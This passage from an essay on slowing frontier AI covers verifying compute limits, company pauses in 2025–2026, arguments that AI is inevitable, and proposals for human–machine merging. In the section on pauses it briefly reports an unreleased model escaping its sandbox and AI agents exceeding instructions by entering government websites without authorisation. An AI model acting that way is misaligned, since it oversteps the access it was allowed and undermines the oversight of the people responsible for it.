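### What a verified limit would have to monitor

Rivals will keep to a limit on large training runs only if they can check on one another. Inspectors would need to know at least:

- where advanced chips go after they leave the factory, including any that dealers resell or smuggle;
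- where the large data centres are and how much power they use;
- what the chips in them are doing;
- how much computing power laboratories spend on smaller experiments;
- who has access to the weights of the most capable models.

Large data centres are the easiest of these to find, because satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. It is much harder to tell what goes on inside. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a cheat could split one large training run among several sites. Developers could keep a log and save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to check the log, though companies and armies would worry about exposing their secrets.

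Any fixed limit also weakens with time. In the example above, after four years a run at the permitted size would produce a model that would have needed 64 times as much computing power at the start. The limit would therefore have to tighten as methods improved, or restrict the research that improves them. The AI Futures Project favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers this to Amodei's idea of blocking any model that becomes more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. A cap on research computing power would cover experiments as well as the final training run, but it would be harder to verify because experiments are smaller and more numerous.

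Anthropic has suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown or pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles, and inspectors from each side lived near a missile plant on the other's territory. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. Nobody can count and destroy algorithms one by one, as inspectors could with missiles.

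A smaller version of inspection has already begun. In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether the company was keeping its promises, including any about speed. This could help American companies trust one another, but it requires the consent of the organization being inspected, and a secret government project is unlikely to give it.

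### Pauses and proposals in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with tens of thousands of other people, which showed that the demand had wide support. Most later proposals were only for a slowdown. The statement was not binding, and AI companies went on training new models.

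*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that such tools did not yet exist, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

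According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. This is evidence that a government can interrupt a leading AI company's business at short notice. But a company ordered to stop selling a model can still train the next one.

OpenAI paused frontier training during the summer after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused training of its most advanced models again from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent but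 "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI halted its most valuable work for eleven days in September while its rivals carried on, which shows that a leading laboratory can stop briefly despite competition. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so switching off the machines is not the difficult part of a pause.

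But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and eleven days is too short to test whether it would accept falling behind. Before the September pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns so far were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

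Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would spend the time on later stages of training it had already planned. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, which is a good argument for verification.

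Even if the six-week delay is entirely sincere, it may barely postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff and AI systems keep finding better methods that the postponed run can use when it starts.

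Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a rapid takeoff, the AI Futures Project estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei also wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A waiting period causes more delay than a single late start because each model helps to build the next, and the wait interrupts that process every time.

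These measures delay superintelligence without preventing it, as Amodei acknowledges. In his September essay he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed the figure to 85. He thinks the driver needs to stop.

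The comparison is fair if researchers can't learn where the danger lies while AI development continues. Amodei thinks they can, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, show in detail how AI goes wrong. He argues that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Much of their disagreement about China follows from this difference in how long the work would take. American companies could slow down by six months and perhaps still keep their lead, but a five-year slowdown would need China's agreement.

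Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Borretti is more hopeful about talks. If Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, he argues, so can the Chinese, and neither side gains by destroying itself. His argument assumes that both governments will come to share his view of the danger, and there is little sign that either does. Parekh wrote in September that neither Washington nor Beijing had taken up Amodei's proposal.

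On the same day as Amodei's announcement, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a possible starting point, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes to agree it next year during Britain's presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Outside checks and incident reports would make a later limit easier to verify. But the compact sets no ceiling on computing power and no waiting period, so a country could sign it and keep building superintelligence if it believed it could control the machine.

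## The wave metaphor and the effects of believing in inevitability

A government that believes nothing can slow AI is unlikely to try. People who hold this belief often compare AI to a wave, a stream or an avalanche. Each comparison implies something about what people can still choose: whether superintelligence arrives, when it arrives, or where it leads. People who make these comparisons seldom argue for what the comparisons imply.

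### Waves, ships, streams and avalanches

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, built his 2023 book around the metaphor of a wave. The opening, reprinted in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), moves from flood myths to real tsunamis, and then to religions, empires and technologies that swept across the world. Suleyman proposes a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it has spread widely. He writes that, as things stand, containing the coming wave of AI and synthetic biology appears impossible.

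This law describes how technologies spread after somebody has invented them, so it can't show that anybody will invent superintelligence. It is also close to circular, since people call a technology foundational largely because it spread.

In *FROM THE PAGE*, another excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2025) says that decisions "at the source can still shape outcomes" and that technologists remain responsible for what they make. This conflicts with the wave metaphor, because people can't control a tsunami at its source. His example of fridge makers who unintentionally damaged the ozone layer also fits the metaphor badly, because governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Having substitutes made this easier, but they still reversed a technology that had already spread.

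Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that Suleyman explains exponential growth in two ways in his book. Sometimes he treats it as part of the nature of technology, and sometimes he attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The difference matters because governments can change costs and incentives but not the nature of technology.

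Other writers use the wave more loosely. Elon Musk speaks of a "supersonic tsunami", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs*. In a gentler version, *tech surfing*, Epping learns to surf with a sail, takes a battering at first and then conquers more and more waves. A surfer can choose a line across the wave or stay on the beach, but cannot make or stop the wave. That is a fair picture of how AI confronts an office worker or a small country, but not of Musk's or Suleyman's position, because the people who run AI companies help to make the wave they describe.

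Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, compare humanity to a "roaring stream" running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. The founders reject the idea that humanity is like a ship's captain who can choose a destination and steer around storms.

Humanity has no captain, but steering doesn't require a single commander. Ships from rival countries avoid one another by following agreed rules, with no admiral over them all. The stream metaphor also works only if there is a single valley floor, meaning one possible outcome, which is the point in dispute. Even real rivers can be redirected. In 1900 engineers reversed the Chicago River, which had flowed into Lake Michigan, so that it drained towards the Mississippi.

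Vinge's avalanche metaphor leaves people more freedom, because a small push can start an avalanche. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he wrote that "we are the initiators", though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. Twelve years later, in his lecture notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he used the same image for almost the opposite purpose. He considered a "hard takeoff", a singularity that arrives within days, and wrote that its warning signs would be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake and that it might be beyond any rational planning. The two uses are compatible if people can influence the outcome only before the slide begins, in which case the early decisions matter most.

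Comparing AI to an avalanche implies that the snow is already on the slope. For AI, the snow would be chips, money and research, and people are still adding to it.

| Image | Whether it happens | When | Where it leads | What its users take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's captain | Open | Open | Open | Somebody is in command |
| Wave to ride | Fixed | Fixed | Each rider chooses only a personal path | The riders don't make the wave |
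| Stream in a valley | Fixed | People can delay it | Fixed | There is only one valley floor |
| Avalanche | Fixed | People set it off | Partly open at the start | The snow is already there |

### "It will come anyway, so join in"

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. By 2023 Musk had fallen out with OpenAI and was launching a competitor, xAI, for much the same reason. He said that AGI looked set to happen, so the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant", and that he didn't want one company to dominate (Fortune, 2023). Barnett and colleagues likewise write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

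People who believe AI "will come anyway" can conclude that they should adapt to it, shape it, or help build it. Each conclusion needs different premises.

Of the possible responses to superintelligence, adapting depends least on whether it is inevitable. A town can sensibly build defences against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Similarly, a school or a government has good reason to prepare for superintelligence if it is reasonably likely, and that reason would be only slightly stronger if it were inevitable.

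People can shape AI only if they have some freedom over where it leads, so a complete determinist can't consistently recommend trying to shape it. Someone who wants to shape AI by building it also has to show that their good influence outweighs the harm from speeding up development. Suppose a new laboratory's careful methods raise the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points, but the competition it adds leaves everyone less time for safety work and lowers the chance by five. The laboratory would then reduce the chance of a good outcome by three points overall. Regulators and outside evaluators can try to influence AI without the risk of adding to this competition.

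People who argue for helping to build AI usually also assume that their own contribution makes no difference because somebody else would do the work. Barnett and colleagues don't rely on this assumption alone, since they also argue that full automation would be good. But someone who thinks superintelligence might be a disaster has to rely mostly on this assumption to justify helping to build it.

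A project may be able to go ahead without any one person but not without many of them. Suppose a company's project needs 600 specialists, and 1,000 people in the world have the skills. Everyone the company hires can truthfully say that the project would have gone ahead without them. But if 401 of the 1,000 refused, only 599 would be left, too few to staff the project. Each person is replaceable only because enough others are willing, and many of those others are willing because they think they are replaceable.

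Nobody knows how many refusals would be enough to stop the project. If every number from 1 to 1,000 were equally likely, each refusal would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that stopped it. A single refusal could therefore matter, because it would have a small chance of a very large effect.

A refusal is more likely to delay AI than to stop it, but a delay still matters. About 170,000 people die every day. If full automation would bring cures for most of what kills them, as Barnett and colleagues hope, an engineer who brings it forward by a day does enormous good. An engineer who brings a catastrophe forward by a day likewise does enormous harm. Mechanize's advertisement for engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable" makes sense only if timing matters, in which case it also matters to people who want a delay.

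The companies don't treat their staff as interchangeable. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which would make little sense if the next candidate were just as good. Still, an ordinary engineer who turns down a job probably changes very little, and gives up whatever influence the job would have brought. This is a good reason to look for joint action, as the 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did, but it doesn't make taking the job harmless.

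### How belief can bring AI closer

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once.

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, describe a similar loop in AI. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide them into a strong camp that considers this inevitable and a weak camp that considers it probable. Anyone who believes AGI is coming has a reason to want to get it first, so companies and states compete. Their spending speeds up the research, and the progress seems to confirm the belief. If AGI becomes inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors "have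 come to believe it is so".

A toy example shows how the loop could work. Suppose ten large investors could fund superintelligence. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 5% if none of them invests, and each one who does adds eight percentage points. Each will invest only if the chance looks higher than 40%, because being left out then seems too dangerous. If all ten think the chance is lower than that, nobody invests and it stays at 5%. If they all think it is higher, they all invest and it rises to 85%. In both cases, acting on the belief makes it correct. The tipping point is between four investors, when the chance is 37% and those four have reason to leave, and five, when it is 45% and the other five have reason to join.

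In the world with ten investors, the evidence would support a forecast that superintelligence was very likely, but that forecast would still depend on what those ten people had decided.

The founding of AI companies fits this pattern. Altman cited Google as a reason to start OpenAI, and Musk then cited the danger of a single dominant company as a reason to start xAI. Each new company gave the next founder more evidence that AGI was coming anyway.

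But belief can't create a technology by itself. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and worked out a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Nobody raced to get there, because nobody knew what to build. In the 1960s several leading researchers believed that human-level AI was a couple of decades away, but their confidence didn't produce it. The loop speeds up development only when investment produces progress, as it has with language models.

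Fisher and Severini also don't measure how much the belief contributes to spending. Companies spend partly because customers pay for today's models, and some of that spending would continue if nobody believed in superintelligence. Their broader argument, that the transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, has weakened since they made it in January 2025, when acceleration of the kind METR later found at Anthropic was mostly a prediction.

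Believing that a race is inevitable can also prevent restraint. In the two-player race described earlier, with a 20% chance of disaster, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 31% likely to do the same. If politicians on both sides keep hearing that nobody can stop the race, their estimates may fall below 31%, and each side will then race because it expects the other to.

Dario Amodei's statements show how much a belief in inevitability can shift. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay he called humanity's coming test "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In the same essay he described stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, as "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he was calling for all frontier AI development to slow down, and in November he delayed his own company's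 next model. He hasn't completely reversed his position, since he still considers a full stop infeasible. But when the head of a leading laboratory says that nobody can slow AI, he is partly describing what he himself is willing to do.

### Who gains from the belief

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, accuses AI companies of the "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that belief in inevitability brings the companies huge investment, light regulation and control over decisions that the public should make. When executives say nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." He adds that researchers go where the funding is, so other approaches to AI are neglected, and that the public will be left with much of the cost if the promised breakthroughs never come.

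jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, an essay written from the political left, separates three claims that tend to run together: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as possible. The essay also notes that AI companies need investors to believe in inevitability, since without their money the product becomes less inevitable. A reader replied that free models are already in circulation, and that a single person had created OpenClaw, an AI agent that caused a sensation early in 2026. This is a fair point about the AI that already exists. It is a weaker one about superintelligence, because OpenClaw ran on models that other people had spent fortunes to train.

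The critics disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps them avoid regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects that some executives warn of disaster to get regulation that would shut out new competitors. Different executives may have different motives, but if the same warnings can serve opposite interests, we can't learn much from those interests alone about whether the warnings are true.

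AI companies can benefit from forecasts that superintelligence is coming soon, but those forecasts may still be correct. It makes sense to discount what the companies say and look for evidence from people who have no AI product to sell. Many such people, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect superintelligence soon and want to stop it. An AI company can also help make its own forecast come true. If the forecast is accurate only because the company intends to go ahead, it gives the rest of us no reason to accept the outcome.

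Critics of the AI industry may be determinists too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found determinism in three texts: a warning of extinction from MIRI, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the present harms of AI. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance if governments stay out of the way, and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality.

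Three texts are a small sample, and "determinism" is too strong a word for much of what they contain. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments act, and DAIR predicts injustice unless communities resist, so both treat the outcome as avoidable. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they say that each group presents its own remedy as the only one, which leaves little room for gradual measures or policies that governments could revise as they learn.

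### An insider's attempt to live with it

In *Import AI 458*, the text of his May lecture at Oxford, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) asks how to live with a future he expects and is helping to bring about: "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" He answers that people can either "explore the future", which means accepting that AI will keep improving and deciding what to do with it, or "retreat from the present", which means dismissing AI and then having to react to whatever happens.

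His own exploring mostly consists of adapting to AI. He gave an AI system the archive of the newsletter he has written for ten years, and it learned to find papers and graph their results, which saved him weeks of work. He found this thrilling, and it gave him a reason to keep writing the newsletter even though machines could now do all of it.

Clark's choice leaves out people who take AI as seriously as he does and want to slow it down. They want this because they believe the forecasts, so they aren't retreating from the present. Clark partly agrees with them, and told the same audience that an elegant slowdown would probably be good. But he describes the race as the situation "we find ourselves in", an odd phrase from the co-founder of one of the leading competitors. In his defence, Anthropic can't arrange a global slowdown by itself.

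Clark compares people who ignore AI to the societies that responded too late to the exponential growth of Covid. The comparison is a good one, but it supports slowing AI down as well as adapting to it. The governments that acted early against Covid prepared their hospitals for the wave, but they also closed borders and traced contacts to slow it down, and New Zealand stopped local transmission for months at a time. Clark ends by saying that people will get a new world only "if we choose to believe in it" and work on it together. He means this as encouragement, but Fisher and Severini could quote it as a description of their loop.

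## The argument that humans must merge with machines

Many people who think superintelligence is bound to come conclude that humans will have to merge with it. They rarely spell out every step, but a full version of the argument would go like this:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. Unaided humans will be unable to match it.
3. People who can't match it will lose their income, their power or their safety.
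4. Merging with machines will let people match it.
5. Nothing else will protect them as well.

It follows that people who want to keep their income, power and safety must merge with machines. The conclusion applies only to people with those goals, so someone who would rather be poor than have a brain implant could accept all five premises and still refuse.

The argument matters even if its first premise is uncertain, though a fair chance of superintelligence may not justify brain surgery. The second premise is nearly true by definition. Most of the dispute is therefore about what happens to people who fall behind, whether merging would help them, and what else could help.

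People who fall behind might still live on property, pensions or legal rights instead of their abilities. Whether merging would help depends on how much information a brain interface can carry, what a human adds to an AI that is already better, and whether someone who merged deeply with an AI would still be the same person. The last premise compares merging with the alternatives, so it is false if people would do better by limiting AI, controlling it or sharing what it produces.

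The argument also assumes that merging will be possible in time. On Kurzweil's dates, unmerged people would have to live alongside smarter machines for about sixteen years. Merging comes too late if nothing can protect them for that long, and anything that can protect them is an alternative to merging. An advocate could reply that laws and treaties might hold for sixteen years but not for a century. That is possible, but it would make merging much less urgent.

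### From phones to uploading

The word "merging" covers arrangements of very different depth.

| Form | What connects person and machine | Where the thinking happens | Whether the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and chatbots | Screen, keyboard, voice | In two separate places | Yes |
| Constant AI assistance | Glasses, earphones, AI agents | The AI suggests and the person approves | Yes, though skills may fade |
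| Implants | Electrodes in the brain | Mostly in the brain | With surgery |
| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts in place of neurons | More and more in the machine | Probably not |
| Uploading | Nothing, once the copy runs | Entirely in the machine | Not if the scan destroyed the brain |

Chalmers describes how the two deepest forms of merging might work. In gradual replacement, a tiny device would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, and this would repeat until no neurons were left. In the kind of uploading that many people expect first, technicians would freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. In 2010 he saw no technology on the horizon that could record a living brain in enough detail while leaving the original intact.

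Some people say the merge has already begun, pointing to our use of phones and computers. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman wrote that it had started a few years earlier, arguing that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. Muskwiki, a fan site, similarly quotes Musk on its page *Merging with AI* as telling an interviewer in 2024 that "you're actually already a cyborg" because of your computer and its applications.

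A phone and its owner don't act as one agent in any ordinary sense. A defender could cite Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued in 1998 that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind. On this view, a phone differs from an implant only in degree. But neither a notebook nor a phone makes its owner a match for a superintelligence, whether or not it is part of the owner's mind. Only the deepest forms of merging could plausibly close that gap, and nobody has tried those. Saying "the merge has already begun" makes uploading sound like the next upgrade, but phones are cheap, familiar and easy to put down, and hardly any of the reasons for buying one are reasons for being uploaded.

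Altman's examples also don't support his conclusion well. He describes algorithms steering people, and admits he found them very hard to resist and became "extremely addicted to the internet". If this is the early stage of merging, people are losing the control that merging is supposed to protect.

Brain implants are also described as merging people with AI. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, Vance writes that Noland Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, got the implant in January 2024. It reads signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor, browse the web and play chess on a laptop. The implant has changed his life, but it gives him back the ability to do things most people do with their hands.

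### Merging as growth

The oldest version of the argument is more about opportunity than danger. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA paper, Vinge (1993) expected intelligence amplification to be "a much easier road" than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on a person should be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one. He suggested fairly modest projects, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and designing art programs around the artist's judgement.

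Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he became unsure. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a machine built from scratch might be kinder. He never claimed that everyone would have to merge with machines, and the best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered well.

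The case for amplification has changed now that AI is ahead. If enhanced people had come first, they could have built and supervised the superhuman machines, but today they would have to catch up with machines that keep improving. Implants could in principle have their own version of Good's loop, since cleverer engineers would design better implants. But every new implant would need trials and surgery, while a company can copy better software onto all its machines in a day.

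Kurzweil treats merging with machines as natural for humans. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements, he says that AI "did not come from Mars" and that building it is a way of "expanding who we are". Fortune notes that he advises Subsense, a company that makes brain-computer interfaces. People did make AI, but that doesn't make it part of them. Parents make children, who then have lives and interests of their own. And if building AI already expands humanity, then humanity is keeping up without implants.

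He has also made the case less gently, warning that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate" (quoted in The Nation, 2026).

### Merging to avoid a conflict

Altman's 2017 post gives a more worrying reason to merge. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. In his view, humans can either work out how to merge with digital intelligence or be its "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one). He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he thought everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another.

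This argument assumes that machines will try to dominate. That is a reasonable assumption. Many AI safety researchers think they might, because power is useful for almost any goal. It is less clear that merging would bring peace. Humans constantly fight over dominance even though they are one species. Merging could produce rival groups of merged people, or one group that rules everyone else.

A team whose members care about one another needs shared goals, and connecting the members more closely doesn't supply them. If engineers can give an AI goals that include human welfare, people could live safely beside it without merging. If they can't, merging would connect a dangerous machine directly to the brain. The best reply is that an implant could add memory and speed without containing a second agent, so the person would still act on their own goals. That is plausible for a small addition,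 but much less so when the machine does nearly all the thinking.

Altman now describes his aims differently. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, compares this with the 2017 post and a 2016 remark in which Altman called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Torres interprets the new statement as an attempt to calm people worried about their jobs.

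The two positions are partly compatible, since an implant could be a tool that augments its owner. But the 2017 argument depends on AI being a rival species. A tool has no wish to dominate anyone, so if OpenAI can keep its AI a tool, Altman's main reason for merging disappears.

By the autumn he was stressing human control. In September he said OpenAI was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", according to Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In 2017 the argument was that people had to enhance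 themselves to catch up with AI, but this proposal would hold AI back instead. The proposal is vague, and Constantin points out that it doesn't specify an initial limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI has also invested in a brain-interface company called Merge Labs, according to Altucher, in *My First Real AI Nervous Moment*, so it hasn't given up on the merge.

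### Merging to stay in control

Musk told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI (*Elon Musk*). He founded Neuralink in 2016. Its long-term goal is a closer symbiosis with AI through faster communication, according to *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024). Musk thinks the connection between people and computers is too slow. He has compared typing, at about 10 bits a second, with a computer's trillion bits a second. Teslarati quotes him as saying that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", meaning that it might help people direct AI and stay worth employing.

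On his figures, the computer handles in one second what a typist would need about 3,200 years to enter. A link a thousand times faster than typing would cut that to about three years. A faster link would help someone who knows what to ask for but can't express it quickly enough. It would do less for someone who can't follow the answer. In July 2026 Musk compared the coming gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and doubted that humans would be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of an interview with The Economist. If the gap is that large, a faster link wouldn't keep humans in control, because they still wouldn't understand enough.

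He nevertheless planned to increase production of implants this year so that humans could keep pace with AI systems that might go wrong, according to Olson (2026) in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until such implants can make them more intelligent. An implant that sends signals into the brain as well as out of it would also give a faulty or hostile AI a more direct way to influence the user.

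Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a more cautious case in *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024). He expects everyone to have the equivalent of a large company of AI workers, whose dealings with one another may become too complex for people to follow. He thinks augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the resulting amount of information and invention. This might not require surgery, because headphones that read brain signals, or even a breakthrough in user interface design, might be enough. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace, but says they may lose their primacy if they don't try.

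This is a good reason for research, but it doesn't show that anyone must merge, because a better user interface would hardly count as merging. One benefit Ball expects could also backfire. He suggests that a close connection would let AI use tacit knowledge that people can't write down, such as a mechanic's feel for an engine. Once the AI had learned it, an employer might no longer need the mechanic.

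### Pressure from people who have merged

Pressure to merge could also come from other people. At the TED 2026 conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people will see a colleague get an implant, hold out for a while as they did with smartphones, and then give in because the advantages "will be hard to compete with" (report of the talk reproduced by Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

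Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one job, so each has a 10% chance. If one gets an implant that makes her three times as likely to be chosen as each of the others, her chance rises to 25% and theirs fall to about 8%. If all ten get implants, each is back at 10% but has taken on the cost and surgical risk. Implants might still make everyone more productive, but candidates would feel pressure to get them even if they didn't, and even if no implant brought anyone close to a superintelligence. That pressure would last only as long as employers wanted a human for the job.

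Ball worries about this more than anything else in his essay. He wants people to be free to refuse to merge for medical, religious or family reasons, but he expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that governments will probably have to protect people who opt out. If governments can do that, people don't have to merge to be protected.

Torres doubts that most people would get the choice, and predicts that billionaires would keep digital life for themselves. That seems too confident, since companies usually earn more by selling to everyone, as they did with phones. Torres's question about who will own the computers that run digital minds is harder to dismiss, because an uploaded person who missed a payment could be shut off.

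### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers arrives at merging by ruling out the alternatives. If we create a world with machines more intelligent than any human, he writes, we seem to have four options, which are extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is obviously bad. Isolation, in which humans and machines have little or no contact, would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with the machines as their inferiors. He thinks this may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than we do, and that it would threaten the significance of our lives even if they valued our happiness above everything. That leaves integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves.

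His "inferiority" covers two different situations. A pet is less able than its owner and has no say. An elected minister is often less able than the department's civil servants but still gives the orders. Humans might likewise be less able than machines while keeping authority over them, which is roughly what OpenAI now says it wants. Chalmers's point about speed is a serious objection, because a minister who needs a week to read what the civil servants write in a second isn't in charge. But people could require the machines to wait for humans to make important decisions.

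Chalmers writes that to match the speed and capacity of the machines in the long run, we will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". A brain that thinks at its natural speed would slow down any hardware connected to it. The people who chose integration would then no longer be biological humans, and integration would differ from extinction only if the uploads were conscious and were still the same people. Chalmers prefers integration to the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than saying that everyone must accept it.

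### Four meanings of "keeping up"

Musk's distinction between control and usefulness is a good start, because "keeping up" combines aims that people could achieve separately.

To earn a living from work, a person must add more value to an AI's output than they cost to employ, but they don't need to match the AI. A person with savings, land or a pension needs to contribute even less. Implants would help people earn wages only if the human still contributed something to the combined work.

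Governing is mostly collective. Voters and judges regularly overrule experts who know more than they do, provided they can get honest information and enforce their decisions. A few thousand merged people might understand the machines better than any parliament, but the rest of humanity would have to trust the merged people instead of the machines.

A weaker party's safety depends on what the stronger party wants and what restrains it. Babies are much less capable than adults but are mostly safe, because adults love them and the law protects them. Orangutans are far more capable than babies, yet people have destroyed much of their forest. A modest gain in human intelligence would do little to protect people from a superintelligence that wanted them out of the way.

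The remaining aim is to matter, which Chalmers fears we would lose if we were inferior to machines. Being outclassed may hurt even if people are rich, free and safe. But people seldom need to be the best at something for it to matter to them, and most people who sing, cook or raise children have never been the best at it, even among their neighbours.

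## What brain-computer interfaces can carry

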